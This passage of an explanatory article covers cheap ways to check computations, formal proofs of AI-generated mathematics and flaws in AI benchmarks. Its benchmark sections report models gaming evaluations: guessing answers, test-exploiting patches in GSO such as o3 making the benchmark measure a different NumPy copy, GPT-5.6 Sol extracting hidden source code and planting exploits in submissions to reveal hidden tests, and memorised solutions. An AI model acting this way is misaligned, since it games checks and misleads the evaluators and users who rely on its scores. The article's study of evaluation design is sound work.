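4. Compare the two results. If they differ, C is wrong.

The check saves steps by computing Br first and then multiplying the result by A. This gives the same list as (AB)r without computing the full product AB. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² steps, so a round, which has three of these multiplications, takes about 3n² steps.

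Here is a small case:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], claimed C = [19 22; 43 51]

The semicolons separate the rows. The last entry of C should be 50. With two columns, there are four possible lists r:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
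| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The wrong matrix has a 1/2 chance of passing a round, and no wrong matrix of any size has a higher chance. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr is d·rⱼ + s, where s is the sum of the terms from the other numbers in r. Once those numbers are fixed, the entry is s if rⱼ is 0 and s + d if rⱼ is 1. These two values differ, so at most one is zero. Since rⱼ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, C fails with probability at least 1/2.

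Each further round uses a new random list, so 20 rounds miss a wrong product less than one time in a million. For two 1,000×1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take about 60 million steps, or 6% of the billion multiplications in the schoolbook method. If one of the million entries is wrong, recomputing 20 random entries has a 0.002% chance of finding it.

The guarantee covers every wrong C, including one designed to look right, as long as the checker draws r after seeing C. It holds fully only when the arithmetic is exact. If the entries are rounded decimals, the checker has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss a small error.

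Freivalds' check takes about n² steps, so a checker doesn't have to repeat the solver's n³ steps. This doesn't prove that checking always takes less computation than multiplying, because the fastest known methods in theory multiply matrices in about n^2.37 steps, and nobody has ruled out a method that takes close to n².

### Checking a multiplication by hand

The old method of casting out nines uses remainders in a similar way. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when you divide them by 9. If a × b = c, the product of the remainders of a and b must leave the same remainder as c when divided by 9.

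The answer 63,018,644 for 7,394 × 8,526 has the right size and the right last two digits, but comparing remainders after division by 9 shows that it is wrong. The digits of 7,394 add up to 23, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the digits of 8,526 add up to 21, which leaves 3. Since 5 × 3 is 15, the product must leave 6, but the digits of 63,018,644 add up to 32, which leaves 5. The correct product, 63,041,244, has a digit sum of 24 and leaves 6.

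A random wrong answer passes about one time in nine. Some common mistakes always pass, such as 63,014,244, which has two digits swapped. Dividing by 11 instead of 9 catches this error. The remainder comes from alternately adding and subtracting the digits, starting from the right. The two factors leave remainders of 2 and 1, so the product must leave 2, but 63,014,244 leaves 7.

These checks work well on the kind of error a model is likely to make. Of the 999 wrong numbers that share the correct product's first three and last two digits, casting out nines rejects all but 110, and adding the test with 11 leaves nine. If the test is fixed, training could teach a model to produce wrong answers that pass it. A checker can avoid this by picking a large random divisor after the model has answered.

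### Proofs that need only a few questions

Computer scientists have extended this use of randomness to problems that seem to have no short certificate. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power asks a prover random questions. The prover may be far more powerful and may be lying. The central method, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, lets the checker verify a sum over a huge number of cases by computing a single term.

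Suppose a prover claims that all four settings of two variables satisfy the condition "x or y", when only three do. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so its sum over the four settings is 3.

1. The checker asks for the expression as a function of x alone, summed over y = 0 and y = 1. The right answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to send another line, such as 2x + 1.
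2. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 57. The right line gives 58, but the prover's gives 115. The prover now has to defend 115 as the sum over y when x is 57.
3. The checker asks for the expression as a function of y when x is 57. The right answer is 57 − 56y. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 58, so the prover has to send something else, such as 114 − 113y.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 12, and computes x + y − xy for 57 and 12, which is −615. The prover's line gives −1,242, and the checker rejects the claim.

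Two different straight lines cross at most once. The lie therefore goes unnoticed only if the checker happens to pick a crossing point, which has a probability of about 2% over the two rounds. With 100 variables the checker needs 100 rounds instead of 10³⁰ settings. (Longer lists of conditions produce curves that can cross more often, so the checker picks from a larger range of numbers.)

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. One such problem is deciding whether a given tour is the shortest, which Sikka and Sikka use as their example of impossible verification. The method can check this in polynomial time, with a tiny risk of error. But the known ways of answering the checker's questions take an exponential amount of work, so even a model that guessed the shortest tour correctly would fail the check.

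According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992, a proof can be checked without a conversation. Anyone who has an ordinary certificate for a problem in NP can rewrite it in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The number of bits to read stays the same however long the proof is. A valid proof always passes, and if the claim is false, any supposed proof fails at least half the time.

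This works because the new form spreads every error across many values. For example, the numbers 3 and 5 can be recorded as the values of the line 3 + 2x at the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. The values at 0 and 1 are the original numbers. If the second number changes to 6, the line becomes 3 + 3x, which matches the old one only at 0. The other 100 values all change, so comparing the two lists at one random point will almost certainly reveal the mistake. The proofs in the PCP theorem use much more complex codes, which also spread violations of the rules that connect one step to the next.

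Ordinary model output has no such coding, so a random check can still miss a single wrong step. Encoding the output afterwards would require a program and a complete certificate, which a model that guessed doesn't have.

Cryptographers have used related ideas to build systems that let one computer prove to another that it ran a given program correctly. If a provider applied such a system to a language model, the proof would show that the provider ran the network as promised. A guessed answer would still pass, because the network did produce it.

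### Formal proofs and the 722 manuscripts

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. As Epoch AI's *announcing frontiermath erdos* explains, a proof that passes Lean's checks is sound as long as the problem statement is formalised correctly. Verifying proofs written in ordinary prose takes a lot of human labour.

Much depends on that check in OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which contains 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, mostly the work of an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announces Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*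 reported that about a third of the results had Lean versions, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, gives about 42% of the main results. By either figure, most of the results had no machine-checked proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the wrong sign, while Infobae credits outside experts.

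Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish a low error rate, because nobody had checked all the others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

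Formal proof moves most of the work from the checker to the author. Until recently, writing formal proofs was too laborious for most mathematics, but models have quickly made it easier. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of code, and that by November Anthropic's researchers could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages. It says that while doing so it found 96 minor errors, which human reviewers had presumably missed, in 47 published papers.

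### A valid proof of something else

A Lean proof verifies the theorem as written in Lean, but not necessarily the argument that a person reads. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

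Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. The Lean version is weaker and rests on a different calculation. The researchers claim only that Lean has not confirmed the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

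The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its lemmas, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues argue that guaranteeing a faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim is about all possible texts, and a mathematician can still compare one paper with its code. *Unit* (2026), which presents a proof checker, proposes making this comparison easier by giving each step of the text its own named counterpart in the formal proof.

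The theorem's statement needs a separate check even if nobody reads the proof. A model could prove an easier statement, add an unproved assumption, or leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", which lets Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the statements in a separate directory and using software to compare the finished proofs with them. A person still has to read the statements, but they are usually much shorter than the proofs.

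### A program or a model as the checker

Programs can run these checks on inputs too large for a language model to work through in prose. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check on 1,000×1,000 matrices take 60 million steps. At one token per step, a response of 128,000 tokens would end less than a twentieth of the way through the first round. Sikka and Sikka are therefore right about checkers that work in prose, since their responses are also limited in length. But the same model can write Freivalds' check in a dozen lines of code, and a laptop can run it in about a second. The user can first test the code on a product known to be correct and on a copy with one entry changed.

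A model can easily cast out nines on two four-digit numbers or check a short derivation within a response. Its verdict on a long prose argument may itself be a guess. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts. The model called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". It may have found a flaw, or it may have reacted to an implausibly large claim without following the proof. A reader can't tell which, because the quoted verdict doesn't identify a faulty step. If the model had pointed to a specific line and explained why it doesn't follow, the reader could have checked that line alone.

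### Tasks with no known cheap check

How much a checker can save depends on the task and on what the model hands over along with its answer:

| Task | What to ask the model for | Work for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | The factors | A multiplication |
| Multiply two n×n matrices | The product | About 3n² steps per round |
| Show that a grammar generates a string of ℓ symbols | The derivation | 2ℓ − 1 rule applications |
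| Square a number, add 1 and keep the last six digits, 60 times | All 60 intermediate values | 60 steps, in any order |
| Find the shortest tour | No short certificate known in general | Often close to solving it again |
| Count the selections of parcels that weigh exactly 50 kg | No short certificate known in general | Often close to counting again |
| Find every pair of conflicting clauses | A quotation for each conflict | A judgement on every pair |

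Checking the repeated squaring saves no work, but it can save time. Once all the values are written out, 60 checkers could each test one round at the same time.

The entries for tours and parcels reflect current knowledge and could change. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times. The hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve satisfiability problems grows exponentially with the number of variables, and researchers rely on it to argue that other tasks are hard. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could start examining it. If the disproof holds, some tasks may have faster methods than researchers thought possible, although these could still be too slow in practice.

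No algorithm of this kind would help with the contract, because nobody has a formal definition of a conflict between two clauses. A user can ask the model to quote the conflicting words for each pair it reports. This makes the reported conflicts quick to check but doesn't reveal any that the model missed.

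## What benchmark scores show about the work done

Benchmarks also rely on quick checks. A program compares a model's final answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code on some test inputs, and the score is the share of tasks that pass. A model can get credit for work it didn't do, and it can also fail a task after doing the work. Some of the best-known benchmarks have had both problems at once, so you can't correct their scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

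### Right answers without the intended reasoning

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the answers are typically whole numbers or symbolic real numbers, and only the answer is scored. Epoch designed the problems to be hard to guess.

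In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 complete chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting to see how the model reached its answers. Thirteen of the chains led to a correct answer. In a substantial minority of these 13, the model was "cheesing", the researchers' word for essentially guessing an answer without going through all the intended reasoning. In one case, it found a correct conjecture and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove it.

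An unproved conjecture doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so relying on one counts as guessing here, although the model had done much of the mathematics. The model did no cheesing in more than half of the 13 cases. OpenAI ran the model and shared only some of the reasoning chains, so the study shows that o3-mini sometimes guessed on FrontierMath, but not how often.

Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* quotes FrontierMath's creators as reporting that a few simple simulations were enough to guess one of the answers. They argued that the models' low scores showed that such guessing fails on nearly all the problems. That was a good argument at the time, since a model can't guess more answers correctly than it gets right in total, but it gets weaker as scores rise.

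Repeated attempts offer another way to limit how much guessing could contribute. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 up to 32 attempts at each problem in FrontierMath's first three tiers, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 29% to 46%. Suppose a blind guess at some of these problems is right 2% of the time. At least one guess would then be right 28% of the time in 16 attempts and 48% in 32, a gain of 20 points. But GPT-5's overall figure rose by only 1.5 points between 16 and 32 attempts, so at most about 7% of the problems can be of this kind. (The calculation doesn't cover answers that are much easier to guess, because the first few attempts would already have hit them.)

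Scoring only the answer can also hide work. Naskręcki, who wrote one of FrontierMath's hardest problems, analysed 11 attempts at it. The solution takes seven steps and ends in a single large number. Only one attempt got the number right, but together the attempts covered most of the solution. Ho and colleagues describe a similar case, in which o3-mini only had to add up its results to get the right answer but didn't.

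Grading the whole proof addresses both problems, because a lucky final answer earns no credit and a nearly complete argument can earn partial credit. In 2025, experts graded several reasoning models this way on the six proof problems from that year's US mathematical olympiad. The models averaged less than 5%, although the best of them had matched top human competitors in contests that check only final answers. Guessing may not explain the whole gap, since writing a proof is a separate skill and the problems were different. Models have since become much better at proofs.

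### Tests as a sample of a program's behaviour

Programming benchmarks usually run the model's code on a number of inputs. This is a spot-check, since most programs have far too many possible inputs to try them all.

*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies "counterfeits", which are wrong programs that pass weak checks. In the paper's example, a program must check whether any two strings in a list have the same length. The counterfeit compares each string's length with itself, so it answers yes for every non-empty list and passes every test where yes is the right answer.

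The researchers mixed correct programs and counterfeits in equal numbers and asked models to tell them apart. Three of the four models in their main comparison were right about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they mostly erred by accepting counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. When asked to predict a counterfeit's output without running it, the weaker models often gave the correct program's output, as if they had recognised what the program was for and not followed its steps.

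These counterfeits had to pass only very weak checks. For one set of problems, passing 10% of the tests was enough. More recent evidence comes from GSO (General Software Optimization), a benchmark with complete test suites in which a model has to make part of a real software project faster without breaking it. Its developers had GPT-5 judge whether each patch was a hack, meaning that it exploited the tests or the measurement instead of improving the software as intended. On average, 30% of a model's attempts were hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts on average, and up to 30% for OpenAI's o3.

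In one of these hacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's program relied on a spot-check. Reading selected rows from a dataset is about 100 times faster if the row numbers are consecutive. The expert's program checked every number to confirm that they were, but the model's program checked only the first, middle and last. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, those three numbers are the same as in the consecutive list 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, so the program treated the list as consecutive and returned row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers, and none of them exposed the error.

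Other hacks involved no guessing. GPT-5 had to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. It calculated the function once for each of the 65,536 numbers in one format and then looked up the values. The values are correct, but the function is no faster for other formats. o3 made the benchmark measure a different copy of NumPy from the one it was supposed to improve.

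Hacks affect GSO's published scores much less than one would expect from these percentages, because a patch also has to reach 95% of the expert's speed-up. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that reached this threshold, though removing them still moved o3 from second place to sixth. The developers confirmed hundreds of the detected hacks by hand, but that doesn't show how many GPT-5 missed.

### Tests that reject correct work

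SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers audited the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), about 16% of the whole benchmark.

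In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accept only one way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention. A model that fails either kind of problem may have done everything the description required.

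A model that solves a benchmark problem may have relied on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter, edit_only, that the problem description doesn't specify, and the model's chain of thought shows that it knew about the parameter from the software's later release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

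OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others accept incomplete fixes. The highest-scoring model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even if all its failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have met a loose test, guessed an unstated requirement or already known the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

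OpenAI's audit also gives some idea of how well newer models recognise loose tests. Its investigator agents could run the code, unlike the models in the counterfeit study. Even so, the agents and their supervising researcher named loose tests as the problem in 4.1% of the tasks, compared with 9.4% for the human reviewers.

### One model, several scores

A score also depends on how the evaluators count certain runs. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In some runs the model cheated, by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task ruled out. The estimate depends on what happens to those runs:

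| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, so the second estimate is especially uncertain.

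In one task, the model cheated by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Unlike a guess, a copied answer is sure to match the stored one, so checking the answer can't reveal that the model skipped the work. Counting the run as a failure is reasonable if you want to know what the model did, but it may underestimate what the model could have done within the rules.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 have a different cause. This benchmark consists of small games without instructions, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The software that connects the model to the games is called a harness. The standard one passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's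 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at several effort settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is not evidence that Astra guessed in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, based on tests of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize found the same pattern in its own runs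 of Astra.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Astra's 99.9% circulated widely next to Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and says TNW had published the comparison itself. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gap.

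### Designing a test that can expose guessing

A test should include instances of different sizes and report accuracy and token use against the number of steps each size requires. An average over all sizes hides the size at which a model stops carrying out the required steps. If the number of required steps keeps rising while token use and accuracy fall, as in RELIC, the model is probably guessing on the larger instances. Token counts are comparable only within one set-up, though. For example, Sol used fewer tokens on ARC-AGI-3 because it no longer had to repeat its reasoning.

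Yes-or-no tests need equal numbers of both answers, so that a model can't score above 50% by always giving the same one. The negative cases should include near misses. Random cases, such as RELIC's strings and GSO's row numbers, are rarely near misses. If a test picks five row numbers at random from 1,000, the first, middle and last will look consecutive about once in a million tries. But if it takes 1,000 consecutive numbers and changes one at random, the program that looks at three positions will miss the change 99.7% of the time, so the test will expose it.

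Someone also has to confirm that each instance has a solution and that the stored answer is correct. Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles are one example of what can go wrong. Stump and colleagues note that Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in 2026. They also had to correct four answers in their own set of 100 questions during later rounds of testing. Three of the corrected answers were the ones GPT-5.5 Pro had given, which would otherwise have been marked wrong.

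Evaluators should publish the token limit, the effort setting and the available tools, because a model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another. In the first round on the Leipzig questions, GPT-5.5 solved 44 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15. But GPT-5.5 ran at its highest effort with up to 128,000 tokens, while Gemini ran at medium effort with up to 64,000, because it timed out too often at higher effort. Stump and colleagues publish these settings, so readers can see that the difference in scores may not be due to mathematical ability alone.

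Responses without an answer need their own column. In the second round, three models attempted each of the 100 questions 20 times:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,043 | 346 | 611 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 406 | 426 | 1,168 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 294 | 1,012 | 694 |

Gemini was correct in 20% of runs and Claude in 15%, but when they gave an answer, Gemini was right 49% of the time and Claude 23%. A missing answer doesn't show that the model recognised its limits, since it may have run out of time or tokens. A test can separate these cases by accepting "not completed" as a response and penalising it less than a wrong answer, because if both score zero, guessing can't lower a model's score.

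The evaluator should draw the checks at random, and only after the model has submitted its final output. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about one task's hidden tests, which would not have worked if the tests hadn't existed yet. Newly generated instances also can't be in a model's training data. The Leipzig questions have been public since June 2026, and Stump and colleagues expect future models to do better on them for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability.

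### Reading a table of results

Suppose a test follows these rules. The model gets a list of parcels, with weights in grams, and has to decide whether any three weigh exactly 50 kilograms together. For each list size, 100 lists contain exactly one such trio, and in another 100 the closest trio is one gram off. The model has to name the trio if it answers yes, and it may also answer "not completed". It runs at high effort without tools and may use 128,000 tokens. Searching a sorted list of n parcels takes about n²/2 steps. The following results are invented:

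| Parcels | Steps | Median tokens | Lists with a trio: right / wrong / not completed | Lists without: right / wrong / not completed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 50 | 600 | 99 / 1 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 30 | 450 | 4,000 | 96 / 4 / 0 | 98 / 2 / 0 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 41,000 | 88 / 7 / 5 | 91 / 3 / 6 |
| 300 | 45,000 | 9,000 | 3 / 93 / 4 | 95 / 1 / 4 |

The model got 670 of the 800 lists right, or 84%, but its accuracy changed sharply across the lists. On lists of up to 100 parcels, it used 8 to 12 tokens per step and was accurate on both kinds of list. This is consistent with the model carrying out the search and sometimes making mistakes, though the table doesn't rule out another method.

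With 300 parcels, the model used only one token for every five steps. It was right on 95 of the lists without a trio because it answered "no" to almost everything. It found three of the 100 trios, about as many as expected if it had stopped after 2% of the search. A valid shortcut would have found the other trios too, so we can conclude that most of the "no" answers at this size were guesses.

At 8 tokens per step, the search with 300 parcels would take about 360,000 tokens, nearly three times the limit, so the table doesn't show that the model could have finished it. The model should have answered "not completed", but did so for only 8 of the 200 lists.

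The evaluators could test whether the model also stops early when it has enough tokens by adding lists of 150 parcels, which would take about 90,000 tokens to search. If the model again used only 9,000 and missed most of the trios, the token limit would not explain the failure. If it used 90,000 and found most of them, the limit would be a more likely reason for the short search with 300 parcels. A further run with code execution would test whether the model can write a program that finds the trio in a list of any size.
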